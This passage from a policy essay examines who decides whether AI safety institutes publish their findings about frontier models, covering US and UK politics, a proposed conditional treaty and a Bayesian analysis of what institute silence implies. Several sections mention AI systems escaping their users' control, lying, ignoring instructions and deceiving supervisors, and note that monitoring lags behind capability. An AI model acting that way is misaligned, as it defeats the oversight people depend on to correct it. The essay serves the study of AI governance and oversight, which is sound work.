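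The American center's agreements with developers are also voluntary, but it has more leverage than those agreements give it because it belongs to a department that can stop a company from selling abroad. A developer that refused it access to a model would be taking a considerable risk. UK AISI has no comparable leverage, and it depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as that of the companies.

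The Trump administration withdrew its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House. The reversal came 17 days after the first news of the request, but 40 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The institute later published cyber tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least one of the two companies resumed cooperating.

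Six weeks is a long time when developers release several frontier models in a single month. The administration did not publicly announce the original policy or change any agreement between the institute and a company, and it could make the same request again. A US government could also use the same method in a dispute that isn't about security, for example if it disliked one of the institute's findings or a British position on trade. British ministers would know this when deciding how prominently to publicise a result about an American model.

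Burnham's response shows how little power a British prime minister has over AI companies. On 30 November he told the parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He had phoned or met the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he had no power to make them accept it.

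## Who decides whether a finding is published

In both the US and the UK, people outside the institute have decided whether its findings are published, so the public may hear nothing even if an institute tests a model and finds something alarming. In June 2026 Trump administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, although it released one on a Chinese model the following month. In November the British government published a warning from UK AISI's directors one day after they sent it.

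### The route from a test to the public

Suppose testers discover that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks. The developer supplied the model voluntarily, may have set conditions on what the testers can reveal, and often hears the result early so that it can fix the fault. The institute's director decides whether the evidence is solid enough to report. Ministers or White House officials then learn of it. The developer, the director and the ministers or officials all have a chance to delay, soften or stop the finding before it is published.

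Developers can also influence what outsiders publish about them. At a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2026, the Labour MP Liam Byrne told Prime Minister Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne published a transcript of the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He did not name the evaluator or say what Anthropic had removed, and a company may have good reasons to protect trade secrets or security details. But an institute that depends on the same company for access would find it hard to refuse a similar request.

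| Step | Who can stop a finding in the US | Who can stop a finding in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model | The developer | The developer, or the White House if it asks American companies to wait |
| Choosing the test | The center's director, the commerce secretary | The institute's directors, ministers |
| Telling the developer | The center; for classified cyber results, the security agencies | The institute |
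| Telling the government | The center's director | The institute's directors |
| Telling the public | NIST, the Commerce Department, the White House | The institute's directors, ministers, the prime minister |

NIST lists six functions for the American center, and none of them requires it to publish its test results. The mandate calls for "unclassified evaluations", so the results are not normally state secrets. But an official can keep a result from the public without classifying it, by telling the center not to release it.

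### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA protects civilian networks.

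The agencies were also to set a threshold of cyber capability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Trump did not mention CAISI, and the commerce secretary, acting through the NIST director, is only one of the people the three agencies must consult.

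The scheme is voluntary for developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

The order provides for sharing the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but not for telling the public anything. It is also unclear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who later wrote to the White House about the order, thought this was up to the NSA director. The text reads more naturally as letting the director decide only which models count as covered, and leaving the three agencies to decide together how to share results. On either reading, a researcher who is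 refused access can't use the order to challenge the refusal, because Trump included the usual clause saying it creates no rights enforceable in court.

The classified process covers only cyber capabilities. Trump did not order secrecy for tests for chemical, biological or loss-of-control risks, and he did not tell CAISI to stop publishing.

### The instruction to stop

A week later, on 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. His office later asked American companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them.

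The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. No official gave this reason publicly. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

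Rivalry between departments may also have contributed to the pause. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and some officials believed it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If the administration had not settled who would assess frontier models, it might have wanted only one office to speak about them in public. That would explain why the pause was tied to implementing the order, and why it covered all model reviews even though the order dealt only with cyber capabilities.

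The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, so the instruction affected only what people outside the government could learn.

### An exception for a Chinese model

The halt was incomplete. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, a week after the Journal's report. CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July and published the results on 17 July, two weeks before the agencies' deadline for setting up the classified process.

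The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long. Its cover is dated 8 July, but it includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day of release, so someone was still editing it then. Ordinary checking or clearance by other officials may explain the nine-day gap.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, but behind the best American models. Its general ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. To make these comparisons, CAISI published its own scores for American models, some of which are shown in the table as percentages.

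| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known flaws in a browser component into attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hard hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another programming language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 |

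Fear of what Mythos could do was reportedly one reason for the halt, but five weeks later the center published a score for how well Mythos Preview attacks browser software. It had switched off some of the safeguards during testing to measure the model's maximum ability. Officials evidently did not consider such a score too dangerous to publish, at least in a report that showed an American model well ahead of a Chinese one.

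The American models also did well on safety. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than they did, and it withstood fewer hijacking attempts than the closed American models. These results are useful, but the report was designed to judge GLM-5.2 and has no section on whether Mythos Preview could help an inexperienced attacker, or on what its developer should fix.

### Tests done and reports published

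The report on GLM-5.2 also shows that by July 2026 the center had run capability or safeguard tests on at least five American models: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. The center's known model assessments since its 2025 renaming all have Chinese models in their titles. Readers can therefore see scores for the five American models, but not a separate official judgement on any of them.

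This pattern began before the halt. The center's last full reports on American models dated from late 2024, when it was still US AISI. A reader who saw only the titles of its reports might not notice that anyone had ordered a halt. If the halt had any effect, it kept the center from publishing some reports, and nobody outside the government knows how many.

The exception has at least three possible explanations: officials lifted the pause in July, they cleared reports one by one, or the pause never applied to Chinese models. The first is the least likely, because a general return to publishing should have produced reports on American models too, and in late November the assessment of GLM-5.2 was still the only news item on the center's home page. The other two would produce the same public record, in which the government publishes findings about its rivals' models and withholds those about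 American models.

Some findings reached the public through companies. Scale AI published the DualChem results, and Anthropic announced the center's praise for its safeguards after the Commerce Department lifted the export controls. The safeguards may well have deserved the praise, but the center had published no report that would let anyone check it. A halt like this lets developers repeat the center's praise without disclosing any criticism.

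### What members of Congress asked for

Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He did not ask them to confirm the halt, explain it or say when it would end.

Budd accepted the security argument, praising the NSA's expertise and agreeing that adversaries might steal or tamper with American technology. He argued for publication mainly for the sake of competitiveness, because open findings help other researchers and companies test and improve models. He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems.

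CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the letter. The report was the sort Budd had praised, and he may have influenced the decision to release it, although there is no direct evidence that he did. His argument gave the White House a good reason to publish findings about Chinese models but a weaker one to publish unwelcome findings about American models, since those findings could help foreign competitors.

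Congress returned to the subject after the government had adopted the term "super intelligence". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* announced a letter from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urging the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and the growing cyber threat. They addressed it to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on super intelligence. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence and heads the country's intelligence agencies, whose work is mostly secret. Neither letter obliged the White House to publish anything.

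### The letter to Andy Burnham

UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter on 29 November 2026. They wrote more about the speed of AI progress than about any single test.

They told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times, they added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

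The directors supported this with the institute's measurements of cyber ability. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the length of cyber task a model could complete had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 was doubling in under five, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. This is good evidence that one dangerous ability is growing quickly, but only indirect evidence about loss of control, since a model can be excellent at hacking and still follow its operators' instructions.

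In the passage Burnham read to MPs, they concluded that AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising it, though they were far from sure of this. They also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self 2026, *Burnham*).

### Whether the letter declares a risk

The letter was official, since the institute's two directors signed it and sent it to the head of government. Its subject, a loss of human control over AI, is as serious as any in the institute's mandate. The directors wrote that this "could" happen, but they expressed great uncertainty and gave no date or probability. They said that the danger was plausible and that nobody had shown existing safeguards to be enough, without saying that it was present or near.

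In the passages that Burnham and the press quoted, the directors did not ask for a law, a pause in development or new powers for the institute. Uncertain evidence may be enough to explain their caution, but politics may also have contributed. A month earlier, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) had described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder.

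Even so, their warning that evidence may arrive late is a strong argument for acting early. The standard in the center's mandate is "demonstrable" risk, so an American official could have replied to the same letter that the risk did not yet meet it.

Burnham put the point more firmly than his advisers had. After reading out their sentence on recursive self-improvement, he told MPs that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment between two quotations. Ministers can overstate a finding they want to use, as well as edit or withhold one they want to play down. Burnham had published the letter, so anyone could compare his words with it.

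### Who published the letter, and the reply

Burnham decided to publish the letter. He told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that it had arrived the day before and that he would make it public that afternoon. The Prime Minister's Office issued a press release on his response at 15:14 and posted the letter ten minutes later. The institute put a copy on its website the same day, at his request.

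British governments usually keep advice to ministers confidential, and no rule required Burnham to release this letter. But it suited his plans for Britain's G20 presidency, and the directors' warning helped him explain why he was acting. A cyberattack, which he said was probably enabled by AI, had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The National Cyber Security Centre had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Burnham might not have released the letter if it had criticised a policy he wanted to keep.

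The government's main answer was a set of four principles that Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt in a "Manchester Compact":

- **Control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts should be able to verify that developers are managing the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts might work inside the companies.
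- **Benefit.** Developers should build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

He asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. At home he ordered an investigation into the attack on the department and a review of cyber defences across government. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services, extends them to data centres and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

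The response was quick and substantial, but its firmest parts concern cyberattacks. The bill deals with organisations that attackers might hit. Burnham offered principles for negotiation and voluntary help with testing to address the letter's central concern, that developers might build systems nobody can control. The transparency principle would make it easier for findings to reach the public if companies accepted it. But it applies to developers, and Burnham did not promise to publish the institute's next warning.

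### What secrecy protects

Some test results should stay secret because they would help the people the institutes are trying to stop. Examples are a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, the code for an attack and a corrected laboratory procedure for a virus. Publishing a software flaw before its owner has repaired it is also dangerous, which is a reason to delay publication until the repair is ready. Trump's order addresses this problem with a clearinghouse in which government and industry check newly discovered flaws and coordinate the repairs.

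Secrecy also protects the tests, since developers could train their models on any questions an institute published. Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy too, because testers see unreleased products. Trump's order makes early access subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Without these protections, developers who are free to refuse would probably share less.

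None of this requires an institute to hide its conclusions. For its report on GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI used a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests and another of sensitive biology questions. It published what the sets covered and how the models responded, but not the requests or questions. UK AISI's compromise was to leave the models' names out of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which protects companies more than it protects the public.

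A conclusion alone can sometimes help an attacker. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model and never refused in ten tests of developing attacks. A criminal could take this as a recommendation. If so, the report was riskier than one on a closed American model would have been, because a closed model's developer can monitor its users and cut them off. Fear of misuse alone therefore does not explain why the center published reports on Chinese models and not on American ones.

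The administration could reply that GLM-5.2 was already public, so criminals would have found out its strengths anyway, while defenders gained from the warning. A foreign intelligence service might learn from an assessment of an unreleased American model which company's servers were worth breaking into. This is a good argument for silence before a release, but a much weaker one afterwards, when anybody can test the model. UK AISI had published its own cyber tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so American silence on those two models hid little from a foreign government.

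### What hidden conclusions cost

People who defend computer systems lose most directly when a finding is withheld. To decide how fast it must install patches, a hospital or a bank needs to know that models can now find and exploit flaws quickly, but it does not need the attack code. An agency that can brief only selected partners will miss many of the organisations that attackers could reach.

Customers and investors also lose an independent check on what companies tell them. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI tested the model on its own software benchmark, which could not have been in the model's training data, and found it significantly weaker at coding than the older Opus 4.6. American developers make similar claims about their models, and CAISI has the access and the tests to check those too.

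Legislators have the same difficulty with the government's own process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen Trump's order, argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". If a classified benchmark has no public summary, the public has to place that kind of faith in the agencies that run it. Congress can hold secret briefings, but members cannot use what they hear to persuade voters or answer a company that denies there is a problem.

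Secrecy is hardest to justify for findings about loss of control. A report that models deceive their supervisors, or that safety techniques may not work on stronger systems, gives criminals little they can use. Developers, legislators and other governments need it most. Publication could still cause alarm over a danger that may not materialise, and news that AI is speeding up AI research might encourage rival companies and countries to race. De Zoete and Burnikell dealt with the risk of alarm by stating their uncertainty plainly. The risk of encouraging a race is harder to avoid, but the companies in that race already know how much AI is helping them.

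## Whether an institute's silence about a risk can be trusted

In November 2024 Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in Time. Countries that joined, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe AI training within their borders once AI came "too close to loss of control". AI safety institutes in Britain, the US, China and other countries would decide when AI had reached that point. Training would continue until an institute declared the danger, so the members would rely on the institutes' silence as well as their warnings.

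### The treaty and its rivals

Barten built on the "if-then commitments" that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended. These are promises that take effect only if testers find specified dangerous abilities in a frontier model. A conditional treaty would stop nothing at first, since Barten considered all the AI of 2024 far below the danger level. Developers could build more general systems later if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, the limit he gave for nuclear reactors.

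He chose the institutes because they know how to evaluate models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private companies that build them. He did not discuss whether they were independent of their governments. Three months later, Kyle renamed the British institute and changed its priorities.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the proposal in more detail. The treaty would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Institutes would examine these models during development, with access to their inner workings, and could demand a safety case from the developer. The institutes would have to be "convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", so their silence need not count as permission.

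Scholefield and her colleagues tied the pause to an institute finding unacceptable risk, but they did not explain what should happen if the institute could not decide. They also left enforcement to the member states. If training instead required an institute's approval, a government that wanted training to continue would need its institute to approve the model. Approval is harder to obtain discreetly than silence, but a government that chooses the institute's director could still obtain it.

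A different draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), needs no declaration from anyone. It prohibits training with more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times that amount. Inspectors can measure computation without judging whether a model is dangerous, so a government gains little by pressuring them. But the limit would also forbid harmless models, and it would need revising as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Whoever revises it would have to make the kind of judgement about danger that the fixed limit was supposed to avoid.

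### The sceptical argument

Barten's treaty depends on institutes that would speak up when it mattered. A sceptic can doubt this on four grounds:

1. Governments can redirect the institutes quickly and without legislation.
2. A declaration that loss of control is near would conflict with the governments' economic and strategic aims.
3. Governments use their power over official experts when a finding is costly.
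4. No other body would make the declaration instead.

If all four are true, an institute's silence gives outsiders only weak evidence that the danger is absent. This holds even if there is no danger and everyone at the institute is honest.

### Power to redirect

The 2025 changes suggest that governments can easily redirect the institutes. Kyle changed the British institute's priorities in a speech and Lutnick changed the American institute's in a statement, and neither change needed a vote.

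Changing an institute's priorities does not necessarily silence it. UK AISI published more on loss of control after its renaming than before. Government testers in other fields work under ministers and still publish bad news. ABC News gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards.

The comparison with cars is less reassuring than it looks, because a government would have far more reason to interfere with a declaration under Barten's treaty. A declaration would stop the most advanced work of an entire industry, while a poor crash test costs one manufacturer some sales. British ministers have so far chosen to keep UK AISI's research on loss of control, but they could choose otherwise.

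### Conflict with the government's aims

Both governments are counting on AI for growth, and Lutnick told the American center to work for American dominance in international standards. A halt in AI training would immediately damage those plans.

Losing control of AI would be much worse for a government than losing some growth, so any sensible minister would want the warning if the evidence were certain. In practice, a minister would have to weigh a possible disaster at an unknown date against a definite loss before the next election. The directors of UK AISI warned Burnham in November 2026 that clear evidence might arrive late. A minister who wants to wait for better evidence can always find a sound scientific reason to do so.

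The treaty would reduce the strategic conflict. A country that stops alone falls behind its rivals, but under the treaty they would stop too, and Barten expected members to verify each other's compliance out of self-interest. The leading country would still give up more than the others. A country that was behind might even gain from declaring the leader's models dangerous, so the treaty could encourage false alarms as well as silence.

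Barten thought a Trump government might be what the treaty needed, because Trump and some of his supporters, such as Elon Musk, had expressed concern about AI. Trump's response to the incidents of 2026 was milder than Barten hoped. In September's voluntary pact, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor their promises, according to ABC News.

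Burnham has a different incentive, because a warning about loss of control helps him argue for his G20 principles. But Britain gives up little by asking other countries to accept those principles, and nobody knows how he would react to a finding that required British companies to stop work.

### Three dismissals in 2025

Neither institute has declared that loss of control is near, so there is no record of how either government would respond. The closest evidence is how the Trump administration treated other official experts in 2025, when it dismissed the leaders of three bodies whose findings had displeased it.

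| Dismissed | Unwelcome finding | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Acting chair and deputy of the National Intelligence Council, May | Venezuela's government was not directing the Tren de Aragua gang | They opposed Trump; no examples given |
| Commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, August | Hiring had slowed sharply | The figures were manipulated; no evidence given |
| Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, August | US air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months | None |

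The best-documented case is that of the National Intelligence Council, which combines the work of American spy agencies into joint assessments. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelans accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. He could justify this only if the gang was acting for Venezuela's government, and the council had concluded in February that it was not.

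CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* uses press reports to reconstruct what followed. On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council to "rethink" its assessment. On 3 April he reportedly wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president. Four days later the analysts issued a new version that added some nuance but largely repeated their conclusion. The government then had to release it in response to an open records request.

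About a week after the release, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience. Her office told reporters that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief*).

If the email of 3 April is genuine, Kent's stated concern when he asked the analysts to rethink was political damage, not new evidence. Gabbard's office called the press account of the emails false. The request could also have an innocent explanation. CSIS points out that Kent may have wanted the analysts to consider what detained migrants had said in government interviews. The FBI found these interviews credible and recorded a partial dissent.

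Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the labour statistics commissioner, on the day her bureau published its jobs report. The report showed only 73,000 new jobs in July and cut the earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Commissioners typically serve four years, but a president can remove them (Associated Press, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics commissioner after dismal employment report*, 2025).

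The White House later gave a better argument. A spokeswoman quoted in Bloomberg Government's *BLS Leadership Vacuum Extends Beyond Head as Roles Sit Empty* said the bureau had published inaccurate data for years and that its leaders had not tried to get more businesses and households to answer its surveys. Large revisions are a fair reason to ask whether the surveys work, but they are also how the bureau corrects its data, and a commissioner who can lose her job over a correction has a reason to avoid making one.

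The bureau kept publishing bad news after McEntarfer's dismissal. Within weeks, it estimated that employers had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than it had reported, a record reduction. This is only weak evidence that the bureau was willing to displease Trump, because Biden was president for most of that year. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an inflation expert who had joined the bureau in 2015, as McEntarfer's successor. Mutikani (2026) reports in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that his appointment might ease doubts about the figures, although he was on leave to work at the White House when Trump chose him.

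The link between a finding and a dismissal is least clear at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its leaked early assessment of the strikes on Iran contradicted Trump's statement that they had "completely and fully obliterated" the country's nuclear programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, about two months after the strikes. But Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that Hegseth removed two senior naval officers the same day and had already dismissed many others, often without explanation. Kruse may therefore have lost his job for another reason.

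These cases support the sceptic's claim that officials are punished for their findings more than the claim that findings are suppressed. The public learned each finding from a leak, a routine release or a records request before the official responsible was dismissed. The dismissals are more likely to affect later findings. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that without evidence to justify the council dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data* (2025) reported that economists feared a similar chilling effect on data collectors. A director of the American AI center would have good reason to conclude that their own job depended on the same thing.

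All three cases come from one administration, however, and they say nothing about how British ministers behave.

### Has anyone suppressed a finding about loss of control?

Neither country's institute is publicly known to have withheld a finding about loss of control. The closest known case is a NIST study of other weaknesses in AI systems. Researchers attacked the systems in a red-teaming exercise in autumn 2024 and wrote a report on their findings. One of them confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025), on a Williams College website, that the report was never published, and dated the decision not to publish it to January 2025.

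People familiar with the matter told Wired that officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the claim about motive rests on those accounts. If they are right, officials withheld a finding without being ordered to, because they expected the new government to object. A former NIST employee said releasing similar studies had also been "very difficult" under Biden, so the problem is not confined to one party.

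The lack of a known case of suppression is only modestly reassuring, because successful suppression would leave nothing for outsiders to find. Nobody outside the government knows what was in the reviews that the American center did not publish after the halt of June 2026. But news of the halt reached a newspaper, as did the intelligence assessments of Venezuela and Iran. Many people would handle a report that a model was about to escape human control, so it might well leak too.

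UK AISI's disclosure of its July 2026 test incident is the best evidence against scepticism about an institute's silence. The institute published within a week, although the report embarrassed both it and two American companies. According to 吕's report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, *英国AI安全机构披露* (2026), the institute said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But the institute's disclosure didn't threaten any British government policy, so it doesn't show whether the institute would publish something that did.

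### Could someone else raise the alarm?

Evidence about AI risks also comes from outside the institutes. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects public reports of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying or ignoring instructions, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The increase may partly reflect more users and more press attention. The observatory shows that outsiders can monitor the problem without testing unreleased models, but it is not fully independent because the British government, which controls UK AISI, also funds it.

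Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, and developers publish test results for their own. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers would let private firms run routine tests but reserve the gravest risks for public bodies with security clearance and deep access to models. Government testers would then be hardest to replace on the gravest risks, where the government has the most reason to interfere.

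The tests may be inadequate no matter who runs them. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Companies, private evaluators and journalists have all made worrying behaviour public, so the sceptic's claim that nobody would fill the gap is too strong when it comes to information. But none of these groups could trigger a halt under Barten's treaty. A government that preferred to carry on could reply that its own institute had made no finding.

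### What an elected government may decide

Defenders of political control can answer that it is legitimate because voters elect governments to choose priorities and taxpayers fund the institutes. Directors are unelected scientists with their own views about AI, and a treaty that let them stop an industry would give them enormous power. A minister who moves money from work on loss of control to work on fraud may be making a mistake, but voters can punish the government for it.

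The reply is strong on priorities. It is also right about the response to a finding, because a scientist's estimate of a danger does not settle how much growth a country should give up to avoid it. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement of a pause to governments, which in democracies keeps that responsibility with people voters can remove.

The democratic case for political control does not justify controlling what an AI safety institute finds. If officials dictate a result or hide it, voters cannot judge whether the government responded well. CSIS draws the same line for intelligence, where policymakers may ask analysts to look again, and often should, but corrupt the process if they press for a particular answer.

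Ministers may have legitimate reasons for telling an institute not to study a risk, but they cannot then present its silence about that risk as reassurance.

### A worked example

The more likely an institute would be to report a risk it had found, the stronger its silence is as evidence that it found none. Nobody has measured that likelihood for either the US or the UK institute.

Suppose an informed outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is close to escaping control. If the danger is real, the institute has an 80% chance of detecting it. The institute never raises false alarms, and it says nothing.

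Bayes' rule shows how far the outsider should lower the estimate. Write D for a real danger and S for silence. The expression P(D | S) means the probability of danger given silence:

P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(S | D) × P(D) + P(S | no D) × P(no D)]

The top line is the chance that the danger is real and the institute is silent. The expression in square brackets is the chance of silence for any reason.

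Take first a candid institute, which declares 95% of the real dangers it detects.

- The chance that it declares a real danger is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.
- The chance that it stays silent about one is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.
- With no danger, it is always silent, so P(S | no D) = 1.
- The risk after silence is (0.24 × 0.10) ÷ (0.24 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.024 ÷ 0.924, or about 2.6%.

Now suppose political pressure means that the institute declares only 30% of the dangers it detects. Its tests are as good as before.

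- The chance that it declares a real danger is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24.
- The chance that it stays silent about one is 0.76.
- The risk after silence is 0.076 ÷ 0.976, or about 7.8%.

Silence from the candid institute should lower the outsider's estimate of the risk by about three-quarters, but silence from the institute under pressure should lower it by only about a fifth. An outsider who found both equally reassuring would underestimate the risk by a factor of three when the institute was under pressure.

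The outsider may not know which kind of institute this is. If both are equally likely, the average chance of declaring a detected danger is 62.5%, and silence lowers the outsider's estimate of the risk to about 5.3%. Secrecy about procedures makes silence harder to trust, even where the testers are honest. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or what it would do with a bad result.

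Candour also cannot make up for weak tests. If Verma is right about detection, the assumed 80% chance of detecting the danger may be too high. At 40%, even the candid institute's silence lowers the estimated risk only to 6.4%. If the institute never tests for the danger, the estimate stays at 10%. Anyone who treats the American center's published record as evidence about loss of control is in roughly this last position, since none of the center's known publications is mainly a test for it.

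### Adding a second institute

Barten's treaty would rely on several institutes, and a second one can help a great deal if it makes its own judgement. If both institutes are candid, and each detects and declares real dangers independently of the other, the chance that both stay silent about a real danger is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.058. Their joint silence then lowers the estimated risk from 10% to about 0.6%.

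Two institutes are much less useful when each declares only 30% of what it detects, even if the pressures on them are unrelated. The chance that both stay silent is then 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.58, and the risk falls to 6.0%.

The result is worse if the same pressure acts on both institutes. Suppose a single political decision allows both to speak 30% of the time and silences both otherwise. If they test separately and each misses a real danger 20% of the time, the chance that at least one detects it rises to 1 − (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.96. But the chance that either declares it is only 0.96 × 0.30 = 0.288, so the chance of silence is 0.712.

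| Institutes | Silent about a real danger | Risk after silence |
|---|---|---|
| One, candid | 24% | 2.6% |
| One, under pressure | 76% | 7.8% |
| Two, candid and independent | 6% | 0.6% |
| One candid, one under pressure, independent | 18% | 2.0% |
| Two under separate pressures | 58% | 6.0% |
| Two under the same pressure | 71% | 7.3% |

A hundred institutes under the same pressure would do hardly any better. They would almost certainly detect the danger, but 70% of the time all of them would keep quiet, so the risk after silence would still be about 7.2%. If the two institutes also used the same tests and made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing and the risk would stay at 7.8%.

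The institutes are partly independent of one another and partly subject to the same pressure. British ministers do not answer to Trump, but the White House's request in September 2026 to delay British testing affected what UK AISI could say about new American models, and most of the leading models are American. Scholefield and colleagues warn that an institute may get the deepest access only to models built in its own country, and the others would then have to accept its results. For an American model, several institutes would then be repeating one American judgement.

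A Chinese institute would be free of American pressure, but it would probably lack access to unreleased American models and might have its own reasons to call them dangerous.

### When a declaration is strong evidence

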